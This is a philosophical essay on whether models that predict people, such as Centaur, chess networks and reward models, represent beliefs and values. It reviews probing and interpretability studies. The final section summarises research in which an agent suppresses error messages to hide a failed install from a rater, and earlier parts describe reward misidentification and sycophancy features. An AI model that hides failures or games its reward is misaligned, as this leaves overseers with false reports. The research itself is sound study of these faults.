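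An interpreter who maximises truth will say that the scores are about the raters' choices, because training fitted them only to those choices. This kind of charity favours reference to behaviour. It works like the greedy reading of Ana, which never attributes a mistake to her.

Grandy's principle of humanity allows an interpreter to attribute understandable mistakes, as with the party guest who took another man's glass of water for a martini. The guest's mistake is understandable because he was looking at the man and talking about him. To say the same of the reward model, an interpreter would have to show that it detects signs of correctness and that these signs caused its error, and the score alone doesn't show this.

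The score could also be more like a desire than a judgment. Developers often use a reward model to train a language model to produce answers that score highly. Together the two models can act, and the score plays much the same role as utility in Lewis's formula. A charitable interpreter might conclude that the combined system wants to give confident answers. If the raters also liked confidence for its own sake, the system would share one of their values, but it could do so without representing anybody as having that value.

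### Having Ana's belief or representing it

Suppose Ana wears a camera for a year. Engineers train a cloning policy on what she saw and did, then use it to control a robot in her kitchen. The robot goes to the left cupboard for tea, and if the tea isn't there, it looks in the one on the right. An interpretationist would say, based on how Ana is disposed to act, that she wants tea and believes it is in the left cupboard. They have the same reason to say this of the robot. But the robot's belief and desire would be about the tea, so charity gives no reason to say that it represents Ana's mind, however exactly it imitates her.

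Now suppose that her friend Tom is staying with her. He prefers coffee, and he has just seen somebody move the tea to the right while Ana was out. If we ask him where Ana will look for it, he says "left". He represents Ana as wanting tea and believing that it is on the left, although he has neither that desire nor that belief himself.

Suppose a state indicates "left". If the tea is on the right but Ana believes it is on the left, the state is wrong if it is a belief about the tea, but correct if it represents Ana's belief. The reverse is true if the tea is on the left but Ana believes it is on the right.

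| What has happened | If it is a belief about the tea | If it represents Ana's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The tea is on the left, and Ana thinks so | Right | Right |
| Somebody has moved the tea to the right without telling Ana | Wrong | Right |
| The tea is on the left, but somebody has told Ana it is on the right | Right | Wrong |

Researchers could easily confuse having an attitude with representing one. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that they linked to sycophancy. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept, so the pattern may be more like a character trait than a representation of sycophancy. Similarly, a state that matches Ana's desire for tea may just make the robot go for tea. Increasing the state's activity would make the robot go to the left cupboard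 more often whether or not the state represents her desire.

We can tell the difference by supplying information that Ana lacks. If we tell the robot that the tea is now on the right, it goes right, as Ana would if we told her. But if we tell Tom, he still predicts that Ana will go left. A model that represents her belief should, like Tom, keep track of both where the tea is and where Ana thinks it is, and base its prediction on where she thinks it is.

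We would expect the model to contain two states that usually agree but differ when somebody moves the tea without Ana's knowledge. One of them might only record where the tea was yesterday, since Ana usually finds out within a day. We could test this by having somebody move the tea while she watches. Her belief would change at once, and so should a state that represents it, but a record of yesterday's location would still indicate the old cupboard.

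Predicting several people's behaviour at once provides further evidence. Suppose one model predicts that Ana will go left for tea and Tom will go right to fetch it for her. If the model itself held both their beliefs, it would believe that the tea is on the left and also on the right. A charitable interpreter tries to avoid attributing contradictions, and so has reason to say that the model represents what each person believes.

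An interpreter could avoid the contradiction by treating the model as one agent when it predicts Ana's behaviour and another when it predicts Tom's, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest for separate conversations. That is less plausible if a single prediction depends on both beliefs. For example, the model might predict that Tom will call out "It's on the right now" when Ana reaches for the left cupboard, but that he will say nothing if she saw somebody move the tea.

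Such a model needs a way to link each belief to the person who has it. Chalmers describes how Feng and colleagues (2024) found such links for simpler facts. They trained probes to detect the names and countries mentioned in a text, and another probe to detect which name a language model had linked to which country. Together, the probes let them recover facts such as "Greg lives in Italy". For beliefs, the links would have to join a person, an attitude and a content. If swapping the links for Ana and Tom made the model predict that she would go right and he would go left, that would be good evidence that it represents both people's beliefs.

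Maia-3 also predicts how different people would move in the same position, because it takes the players' ratings into account. A strong player may see a threat that a weak one misses. But the model might only use the rating to adjust how probable certain mistakes are, without representing what anyone has noticed.

### Does charity make success too easy?

DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism leads us to attribute too many mental states to artificial systems. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, welcomes Chalmers's quasi-beliefs as a way to avoid this, because people can use them to describe a language model without attributing human beliefs to it.

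The problem is worse for values because people care about so many things. An interpreter who wants to make sense of a reward model can nearly always find some value that its scores roughly follow. If longer answers score higher, the interpreter can say that the scores refer to thoroughness.

Tadeusz Zawidzki, developing Dennett's view, argues that interpreters must be tracking real patterns, since natural selection wouldn't otherwise have favoured interpretation. This gives us some reason to trust our interpretations of people and animals, but much less for networks trained to imitate people, because our ancestors never had to interpret such networks.

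Behaviour alone is enough to rule out some overly charitable interpretations. If a policy gives left a 73% probability every morning whatever the log contains, that number predicts its output perfectly, and we gain nothing by saying that the policy represents Ana's liking for tea. If a reward model measures only length, the claim that it tracks thoroughness will fail for padded answers. Lederman and Mahowald apply the same standard to the apple, but they leave open how much simpler and how accurate an explanation has to be. Interpretationism as they describe it also requires only patterns in behaviour, not particular internal states.

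Evidence about a model's internal mechanism restricts charitable interpretation further. Imagine two cloning policies that always give the same output. One uses h and k, the states that seemed to play the roles of Ana's belief and desire. The other is a lookup table like Blockhead's. An interpreter who considers only behaviour must treat them alike. A computational interpreter can increase h in the first policy and check that the effect on its prediction depends on k, as the effect of a belief depends on a desire. The second policy has no such state, and changing an entry in its table changes only one prediction. So a claim that a model represents Ana's belief can turn out to be false even if it fits the model's behaviour perfectly, which is a good reply to the charge that an interpreter who looks for reference is bound to find it.

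A model's mechanism can also favour one interpretation over another that fits the same behaviour. Karla's choices could mean that she thinks dismissal is likely, or that she thinks it unlikely but dreads it. Suppose a network that predicts her has one set of numbers that changes only with news about her firm, and another that changes only with how badly she needs the job. We could take the first set to represent her probabilities and the second her utilities. On the other interpretation, her probabilities would depend on both sets. The first interpretation describes the network more naturally, but a network organised differently might predict Karla just as well, so this doesn't show which interpretation is true of her.

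Examining the mechanism doesn't rule out every false success. A robot controlled by h and k would pass the same test even if h and k were the robot's own belief and desire rather than representations of Ana's. Chalmers accepts that nobody yet has a complete theory of how a system's attitudes depend on its workings.

### If the interpreter's interests matter

Dennett sometimes seems to make interpretation depend on what is useful to the interpreter. Williams objects that this would be a bizarre account of what beliefs are, because each person's beliefs would exist only relative to somebody else's perspective. That perspective would consist partly of beliefs and desires, which would depend on further interpreters.

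*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* argues that a correct interpretation doesn't depend on the interpreter's particular interests. To interpret a lion, we would have to respect what matters to the lion. The interpreter may also use any facts, such as facts about ultraviolet light when interpreting bees, which can see it. The only interest an interpreter needs is an interest in truth. Following the philosopher John Hawthorne, the paper holds that every agent has this interest, because anyone who wants to know whether the tea is on the left also wants to know whether it is true that the tea is on the left.

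This works well for Ana. Noam Chomsky observed that what people call water depends on human concerns as well as chemistry. A cup of tea can contain a higher proportion of H2O than seawater does, but people call only the seawater "water". So an interpreter who wants to know what Ana means by "tea" can consider what matters to her.

A reward model, however, doesn't seem to have any interests to respect. Even an interest in truth wouldn't decide between "raters will choose this answer" and "this answer is honest", because each can be true or false. If interests are to settle the interpretation, they must be the interests of the people who use the model. One company might use it to forecast what raters will choose, and another might use the same model to filter out dishonest answers. Both could then be right about what the score refers to, which is close to the result that Lederman and Mahowald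 found odd in the case of the two teams.

Williams's worry about circularity wouldn't arise here, since what the companies want doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the model. But the score would refer to honesty only because people use it to measure honesty, as a gauge's needle refers to pressure. We would learn nothing from this about what the model had acquired from the raters' choices. Yet neither company's interests affect whether the score goes up when an answer deceives the raters.

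## What has been found inside models that predict or imitate people?

Researchers have looked inside several networks that learned to predict behaviour. We can ask three questions about each result. Does the network's activity carry information about what a person believes or wants? Does the network use that information in its predictions? When the belief is false, or the person fails to act on it, does the activity match the belief rather than the facts or what the person did? Among networks trained only on records of human behaviour, the clearest positive results concern chess players' skill, which is neither a belief nor a desire.

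### Skill at chess

Karvonen's chess network keeps track of the pieces, in a form that he could read and edit, and of how good the players are. Its input was only the moves, but the database lists each player's Elo rating, a measure of strength based on past results. Karvonen first trained a linear probe to estimate White's rating from the network's activity between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most games in the database involve ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor guess is rarely off by much. He then tried the easier task of distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the trained network and 69.3% on the untrained one.

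To test whether the network uses this information, Karvonen averaged its activity over 2,000 high-level games and subtracted the average over 2,000 low-level games. He then added this "skill direction" to the network's activity, or subtracted it, while the network played against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the network's score over 5,000 games, counting a draw as half a win.

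| Start of the game | No edit | Skill direction added | Skill direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The network seems to use its estimate of skill. Subtracting the direction might just have damaged the network, but Karvonen kept the edits small enough that over 98% of its moves stayed legal. Damage also can't explain why adding the direction improved its play so much after the random moves.

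The random openings also show how hard it is to say what this estimate represents. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as played by weak players, although no player chose the random moves. This is an understandable mistake, based on misleading evidence, if the network's state represents the players' skill, but it isn't a mistake if the state represents how good the moves have been so far. It is also hard to tell whether the network represents a player as strong or just plays more strongly itself, because all it does is predict moves.

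The network's record of the board isn't evidence that it represents players' beliefs either. Both players in online chess can see every piece, so an internal state that tracked the real position would nearly always match one that tracked a player's belief about it. Players do have false beliefs about threats and plans, but Karvonen's probes tested for piece positions and player ratings.

### What a probe might be reading

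The 69.3% from the untrained network shows that a probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing about chess. The network's weights are random, but its activity still depends on the moves it receives, so a probe can pick up anything in those moves that goes with skill, such as an opening that strong players favour. The probe then relies on a surface correlate, an easily detected feature that usually accompanies the property the researcher is studying.

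A probe for beliefs can go wrong in the same way. Suppose somebody moves Ana's tea every 20 days and she always finds out a day late. Her belief about where it is will be correct on 19 mornings out of 20. If a state in a network records only the tea's actual location, a probe that reads this state will be right about her belief 95% of the time, but wrong every morning her belief is false.

Researchers use different controls to check whether a probe's success reflects what the network learned. Probing an untrained network shows how much a probe can get from the input without any help from the network's training. A powerful probe might also learn the answers for itself, so Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 that researchers train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those nearly as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network.

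Neither control would reveal that a probe reads the tea's location instead of Ana's belief, because a trained network may well compute the location and a random one may not. To detect this, we need a set of mornings on which Ana is wrong about the location as often as she is right, so that a probe that read only the location would do no better than chance. We also need mornings when she absent-mindedly opens the wrong cupboard, to rule out a probe that reads her next movement. Even if a probe passed these tests, we would still need to intervene on the network to show that it uses the information.

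### Other games and gambles

Before Karvonen's work, researchers had found a representation of the board state inside a network trained on randomly generated games of Othello. The same methods gave poor results on a network trained on 132,921 games between people. Karvonen suspected that this was too few games, and his chess database was about 120 times as large. If he is right, a representation that researchers can't find in a network trained on a small behavioural record might still be learned from a larger one.

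*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes two other networks trained on human choices. One, by Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), was trained on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of the game 4-in-a-row. It predicted the moves well enough to reveal systematic failures in a psychological theory of how people plan. This result shows how predictable the players are, but not whether anything inside the network stands for a player's plan.

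Peterson and colleagues (2021) come closer to desire. They trained a network on about 13,000 problems in which people chose between gambles, and it captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also independently reproduced the S-shaped utility curve of prospect theory, an account of risky choice, on which an extra pound matters less the more a person already stands to gain or lose. The curve describes how much people want money, but only for people in general, and calling it utility assumes a particular way of separating what people want from how they treat probabilities. The results also showed that the value people place on a payoff depends on the context, so we shouldn't treat the curve as a fixed desire that each person brings to every gamble.

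### Artificial agents with false beliefs

Researchers can create false beliefs much more easily in an artificial world. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained an observer network to predict the behaviour of simple artificial agents moving around an 11-by-11 grid with walls and coloured objects. These experiments can show what a network may learn from behaviour when researchers know the agents' preferences and how far the agents can see. Because the agents weren't human, the experiments can't show that a network represents human mental states.

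One part of the observer summarised an agent's behaviour in earlier runs, another summarised the current run, and a third used both summaries to predict what the agent would do next. In one experiment, each agent usually strongly preferred one of four objects. The researchers limited the summary of each agent's earlier runs to two numbers, and the observer's summaries grouped the agents by preferred object, even when it had learned only to predict the next step.

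The observer's predictions also distinguished an agent's preference from its next action. When an agent preferred the pink object but was shut in a chamber with the blue one, the observer predicted that the agent would take the blue one, because each further move carried a penalty. A representation of a desire ought to work this way, although in a richer world desires and actions could differ in many more ways.

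To study beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues adapted the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with children. Sally puts something away and leaves the room, somebody moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. In the grid version, an agent passed its favourite object on the way to a place it had to visit first. When it got there, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see two squares in each direction. If it saw the swap, it became much less likely to go back to where the object had been. If the swap happened out of sight, its next move was the same as if nothing had changed.

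The observer could see the whole grid, including swaps the agent missed, yet it still predicted that an agent that had missed the swap would carry on as before. It did this even for agents that weren't in its training data, but it never learned a sharp limit to what an agent could see, so it overestimated the effect of distant swaps. When the agents differed in how far they could see, it inferred each agent's range from that agent's past behaviour.

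A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) reports a replication of this work and attributes the network's success to patterns in its training data, about 10% of which consisted of false-belief scenarios. That can't fully explain the original result, because Rabinowitz and colleagues found the same pattern of predictions even when the observer had never seen a swap during training.

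The observer may still have learned something less than a concept of belief. It could follow the rule that an agent heads for wherever its favourite object was when the two were last within a few squares of each other. For these agents, the rule gives the right answer whenever the agent is wrong about where the object is. An interpretationist might say that following such a rule is enough to represent these agents' simple beliefs. Someone who thinks that representing a belief requires a distinct internal state would want to find and edit that state, but the Sally-Anne result concerns only the observer's predictions.

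Rabinowitz and colleagues also built an observer that could predict what an agent believed, but they had to train it on reports of those beliefs. They gave each agent an additional output that reported where it took each object to be, and trained the observer to predict these reports as well as the agent's actions. The observer was therefore no longer trained on behaviour alone. Rabinowitz and colleagues warn that the method depends on access to other agents' hidden beliefs, access that people rarely have. The reports came from the same memory that guided the agents' movements, but had no effect on those movements.

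### Centaur

Centaur is the largest such model of human behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw, and what they chose. The collection, called Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They added a small set of weights to Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 and trained those weights to predict the choices, ignoring errors on the rest of the text. Llama had already been trained on an enormous amount of writing, so Centaur learned from both writing and behaviour.

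Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose choices they had kept out of its training. Its average loss was 0.44 per choice, on the same logarithmic scale as for a cloning policy. Llama without the additional training had a loss of 0.58, and psychologists' specialised models had a loss of 0.56. Centaur therefore typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models.

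One of the experiments, the two-step task, depends directly on what people believe. A player chooses one of two spaceships, then looks for treasure on the planet where it lands. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally flies to the other. If a player finds treasure after one of the unusual flights, she will choose the same ship again if she repeats whatever led to treasure. But if she thinks about where the ships usually go, she will choose the other ship, because it is more likely to return her to the planet with the treasure. People use either strategy or a mixture, and Centaur produced the same variety when it generated its own runs of the task.

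This doesn't show that Centaur represents the player's beliefs about where the ships go. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for evaluating the first choice as a planning player does. Centaur might have learned such a mechanism without anyone building it in, but the pattern of its choices can't show whether it did. Binz and colleagues suggest that future work examine how Centaur represents knowledge.

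Centaur also behaves quite unlike a person on some tasks. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Bowers and colleagues tested its memory for lists of digits. It could repeat lists of up to 64 digits perfectly, and it either retained a whole list or lost it, whereas people's memory fails gradually. Namazova, Musslick and colleagues (2025) conclude that Centaur isn't yet a reliable simulator of participants or an accurate model of cognition. A model can therefore predict people's next choices well in familiar experiments without sharing the limits that produce those choices.

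### Does Centaur use what the participant saw?

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that Centaur largely ignores the experiment described to it. If so, a state in Centaur could hardly represent what a participant believes about that experiment. They took the four tasks on which Centaur predicts people best and made three altered versions of the text: one without the instructions, one with the instructions replaced by an order to always answer J, and one with only the participant's choices.

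Centaur still did better than the specialised psychological models on all four tasks when it had no instructions or misleading ones. With only the choices, it did better on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a participant's habit of repeating or alternating answers. But Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text, so it didn't use those cues alone.

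The misleading order is a weaker test than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what the participant does, and the rest of the text showed the participant pressing other keys as well as J. A sensible human reader would also conclude that this person wasn't following the order. Similarly, the description of each round may be enough for Centaur to infer the task, as Liu and Ding acknowledge for earlier tests that left in some of the instructions. The results with only the choices are harder to dismiss, because Centaur had no information about what the participant saw.

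Oh and Gobet tested the charge more thoroughly by training fourteen smaller models in the same way, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. Models with about a billion parameters or fewer could match Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet then replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders, but kept the format of the text and the participants' choices. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance.

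Part of that drop may have come from the strangeness of a text full of placeholders. In a second test without placeholders, Oh and Gobet found that changing the order of the rounds made no difference to the models in a task where the rounds were independent, but did matter in a task where earlier answers determined what came next. These results are good evidence that such models use the content of an experiment as well as people's habits. They don't show whether a model represents how a participant understood that content. A model that connected the options on the screen directly to a probability for each choice would also fail when the options disappeared.

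Oh and Gobet see these models as estimates of how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and say that they don't explain how a person arrives at a choice. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, go further and call Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. They point out that a serious theory of memory would rule out, for example, people remembering long lists better than short ones, whereas Centaur could learn to predict such people just as easily. This is a strong objection to treating a good fit to behaviour as a theory of the mind. But a network that could have learned a psychology no person has may still have learned something about how people actually think, and we would have to look inside it to find out.

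### Centaur and the brain

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a weighted sum of features of Centaur's activity to the activity in that region, then tested it on scans they had held back. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did at every layer they compared. The internal quantities of a conventional psychological model predicted them considerably less well than either.

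Training on choices alone brought Centaur's activity closer to brain activity. Like a successful probe, this is evidence of shared information, but that information needn't concern beliefs or desires. Participants in the scanner also saw pictures and learned whether they had won, and these events affect brain activity too. Centaur had trained on the two-step task with a different cover story, so it may have tracked the task's events better than Llama did. To connect Centaur's activity with a belief, we would need moments when participants saw the same thing but believed different things about it.

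A second comparison, using scans of five people reading 1,000 short sentences, found that the additional training made very little difference. Pooled over all layers, the correlation with brain activity rose by 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and the rise wasn't statistically significant in any single layer. Binz and colleagues ran this test mainly to check that the additional training hadn't made the match worse, and the result is better evidence for that than for an improvement.

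Orr and colleagues consider it a serious overreach to claim that Centaur is the state of the art in matching human brain activity. They call the match speculative and object that Binz and colleagues don't relate Centaur's overall organisation to the brain's, as researchers have done for some older models of the mind. Their objection doesn't undermine the correlations, but it limits what we can infer from them, because two systems can carry the same information and use it in completely different ways.

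### The same person in different tasks

Psych-101 doesn't link the same person's choices across different experiments, so Centaur had little chance to learn what stays the same about someone across tasks. To fill this gap, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026, *Cross-Centaur*) recruited people for twelve tasks, including gambles, learning problems and games about sharing money. Each person was meant to complete six, and the public data contain 261,551 choices by 591 people. Their model, Cross-Centaur, predicts what a person will do in one task from what they did in another.

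Cross-Centaur predicted new participants slightly better than Centaur did. In "bandit" tasks, people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. When Cross-Centaur had seen a person's choices only in a different category of task, its loss on bandit tasks was 0.787, against 0.828 for Centaur. It therefore typically gave the person's actual choice about 1.04 times the probability that Centaur did. Some of this improvement could come from training on the new tasks. However, when Asano and colleagues varied the behaviour they gave the model, they found that its advantage depended on having the same person's choices from the first task.

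Asano and colleagues report that they used probes to decode people's tendencies from Cross-Centaur's activity. After the model has processed a person's behaviour in one task, its activity is organised according to that person's tendency in the task it is about to predict. The model seems to use evidence from the first task to estimate something relevant to the second. This matters because a state that combines many kinds of action is a better candidate for representing their common cause than a state tied to one kind.

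That something may not be a desire. A person who shares money generously in one game and cooperates in another may care about other people, or she may want to look good to the experimenters. Asano and colleagues measure her tendencies by what she does, so a probe that finds a tendency has found a prediction of her behaviour in the other task. It can't distinguish what she wants from a general disposition to act that way. Cross-Centaur is also built on a language model, so some of the information it encodes about generous people may come from the text that model was trained on.

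### Who believes what in a story

Stories are a convenient way to study beliefs in language models, because the writer decides what is true and what each character knows. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used short stories in which something changes and the main character either notices or doesn't. They successfully trained linear probes to read off from the models' activity whether a statement was true according to the character, and whether it was true according to someone who knew everything. Shifting the activity along the directions found this way also changed how well the models answered questions about the characters' beliefs.

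So the models carried information about the character's belief as well as the facts, and the interventions suggest that they used it. But the two versions of each story differ mainly in a sentence stating whether the character saw the change. A probe could predict the character's belief by combining that sentence with the facts, even if the model had no general way of representing beliefs. To rule this out, researchers would need stories in which characters form false beliefs in many different ways, such as by hearing a lie or misremembering.

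Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, looked more closely at how a model tracks characters' beliefs. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers copied selected activity from the model's processing of one story into its processing of another, and checked whether the answer changed as their hypothesis predicted.

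Prakash and colleagues found that the model gives each character, container and drink an internal tag that records the order in which it appeared. The model combines the tags for Bob, the bottle and the beer in its representation of the word "beer". When a question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model uses their tags to find the drink's tag, then uses that tag to retrieve the word. The researchers call these steps lookbacks. If the story adds that Carla can see what Bob is doing, the model creates another tag that links the two characters, and uses it to retrieve information about Bob's actions when answering a question about Carla.

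This is much better evidence of use than a probe alone. But in the simplest stories, Bob believes the bottle holds what he put in it, so a record of who did what would give the right answer without representing any belief. The link between characters is more informative because it lets the model answer correctly about what Carla believes is in a bottle she never touched, so the answer can't come from a record of her own actions. If she couldn't see Bob, the right answer is that she doesn't know what the bottle holds. That case tests whether the model keeps Carla's knowledge separate from the facts, but it doesn't test whether the model can represent a false belief.

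## Do reward models represent what people value?

Like Maia-3 and Centaur, a reward model predicts what people will choose. But developers also use its score to measure how good an answer is, which makes sense only if the score follows what raters value.

### What the score could follow

Suppose a rater compares two summaries of a 40-page medical report. She values accuracy but can't check the whole report, so her choice depends on how accurate she believes each summary is. The developer has told her to favour cautious answers, so she may approve of one that she wouldn't pick for herself. She also tends to pick the longer summary, or the one that agrees with what she already thought. The reward model's score could therefore track her values, her beliefs about what she is reading, what she approves of when asked, or a surface feature such as length or agreement with her views.

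Tracking raters' values, the truth, or raters' approval could help a reward model predict which answers raters choose. Raters' values affect their choices on every subject, so a model that tracked them could predict choices on subjects absent from its training data. When a rater is mistaken about an answer, her choice follows her belief, so a model that tracked the truth would predict her choice less well than one that tracked her belief. Her approval is even closer to the recorded choice, because it already includes the effect of the instructions she was given.

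A reward model can lower its training loss by using any surface feature that correlates with raters' choices, whatever the reason for the correlation. If raters prefer the longer answer 65% of the time, a model that looks only at length lowers its average loss from 0.69 to 0.65 per comparison. Length is also much easier to compute than accuracy. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reviews research which found that reward models often favour longer answers even after researchers have balanced the training data.

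### Proxies that fit the data

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) were, as far as they knew, the first to apply methods for interpreting neural networks to reward functions. They made learning easy by training networks on the true reward instead of human comparisons. In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid and earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners. When given handmade images, the trained network output about 1 if there was no goal block, and about 0 if there were two blocks and the agent had just reached one of them. The agent hides the block by standing on it, so the network had learned to reward the absence of a visible block. In the submarine game Seaquest, another network relied mainly on the part of the screen that displays the score.

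A faulty reward can still produce the right behaviour. Michaud and colleagues trained agents on the faulty grid reward in a new grid with two goal blocks, and these agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But if the grid contained an object that deleted the goal blocks, an agent trained on the faulty reward would go to it.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found much worse results with comparisons. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons, then trained a robot to maximise the model's score. A computer generated the comparisons from a known reward, so human mistakes can't explain the poor results.

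| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a lower value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's, instead of a smaller distance between them. That value kept falling after the spoon passed the mouth, so the robot could score even better by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. On average, the model gave 277 to the robot trained on its reward and 124 to the robot trained on the true reward, so the fault lay in the learned reward and not in the robot's training.

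A reward model's accuracy on new comparisons is weak evidence that it tracks the intended property, because those comparisons usually contain the same coincidences as the training data. Tien and colleagues found cases in which higher accuracy went with worse behaviour. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs, such as the robot's joint speeds, helped a lot.

### Scoring every word

Reward models for language are harder to test because nobody can write down the true reward. Christian and colleagues (2025) used ten publicly available reward models to score every word and word fragment in the models' vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary has between about 128,000 and 256,000 entries. The models generally gave higher scores to words with pleasant associations. When the question was about the worst thing ever, they gave higher scores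 to unpleasant words, so the scores depend on what the question means.

Some other patterns have little to do with value. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. For the question about the worst thing, this held in eight of the ten models even after the researchers adjusted for how pleasant each word was. Many entries, such as fragments of computer code, scored badly as answers to both questions. That is reasonable if the score measures how good an answer is, but it means we can't read the score as the value of the thing the answer names.

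Christian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings with those of a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation between a model and the website's users was 0.29, so they put roughly 65% of pairs in the same order. The average correlation between two models was 0.55, which corresponds to agreement on roughly 78% of pairs. The users ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320th.

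This is weak evidence that the models misrepresent their own raters, because the website's users were different people, saw pictures, and were asked which item they ranked higher, not which answer was better. The disagreement between models is more informative, since developers built them for much the same purpose, but the training data is too poorly documented to show what causes the disagreement.

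One discrepancy seems to come from a proxy. The website's users ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,000 items, while the models' average rank was 6,591st. The researchers suggest that names of minority groups appear unusually often in answers that raters rejected as harmful. If so, the models learned to penalise a term that often occurs in the abuse the raters objected to.

### Which features raise the score?

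Several recent studies use sparse autoencoders to find out how a reward model arrives at its score. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express the model's internal activity as a sum of a few "features" drawn from a very large set. Researchers then try to work out what each feature responds to.

*IR³* (2026) explains why this suits reward models, and applies it to a reward function reconstructed from a model's behaviour. The last layer only takes a weighted sum of the final activity h, so the score is w·h + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If h is approximately a sum of features, each with strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, then

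score ≈ b + Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ).

A feature with strength 2 whose direction has a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so each score can be traced to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) applies one to an existing reward model as it processes chosen and rejected answers from safety data. It keeps the features rated most relevant to safety and tests them by corrupting or cleaning the preference data.

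This is better evidence than a probe gives that the model uses a feature, since the sum shows how much each feature contributes. But the label on a feature is an interpretation. A feature labelled "safety" might respond to danger, to whatever raters disapprove of, or to stock refusal phrases, and any of these would affect the score in much the same way on ordinary examples.

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity of a language model, not a reward model, during high-reward and low-reward attempts at reasoning. A small subset of the 16,384 features separated the two groups well, scoring 0.79 on a measure of separation whose maximum is 1. These features seem to have tracked mostly whether an attempt was finished, so labelling them features of good reasoning would probably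 be misleading. 99% of the high-reward attempts put a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. Given one attempt of each kind, a classifier that used only the length, the box and whether the reasoning section had been closed could pick out the high-reward one 70% of the time.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a reward model with no proxies of this kind would inherit its raters' mistakes. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what it learns when raters see only part of what an AI system did. Let s be everything that happened and o the part that the rater sees. Let G(s) be how good s is by her own standards, and B(s′ | o) the probability she gives to s′ after seeing o. If each s always produces the same o, a standard reward model with unlimited data learns, up to an added constant,

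G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′),

where the sum runs over everything that might have happened. This is how good s looks to her.

In the paper's main example, an AI agent has installed graphics drivers and now has to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. The rater reads only the log. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the agent either never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

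Suppose not trying is worth 0 to the rater, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, because she dislikes concealment. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log conceals a failure, the log is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−6) = −3 to her. The reward model therefore learns to give a hidden failure −3 and a visible one −5, although she would prefer the visible one if she knew what had happened. Since a successful installation looks the same with or without the command, the agent does best by always using it, unless the rater is more than 5/6 (83%) sure that a silent log conceals a failure. In simulations with an artificial rater, the agent's behaviour changed at exactly this threshold.

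Suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, the NumPy package installs silently by default, and a suspicious rater assumes that silence means the agent didn't install it. The agent learns to print a long log that she would rather not read, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call hiding an error deceptive inflation. They prove that if the policy that looks best to the rater isn't the best, and the best policy doesn't look best to her, the agent will show at least one of these faults compared with the best policy.

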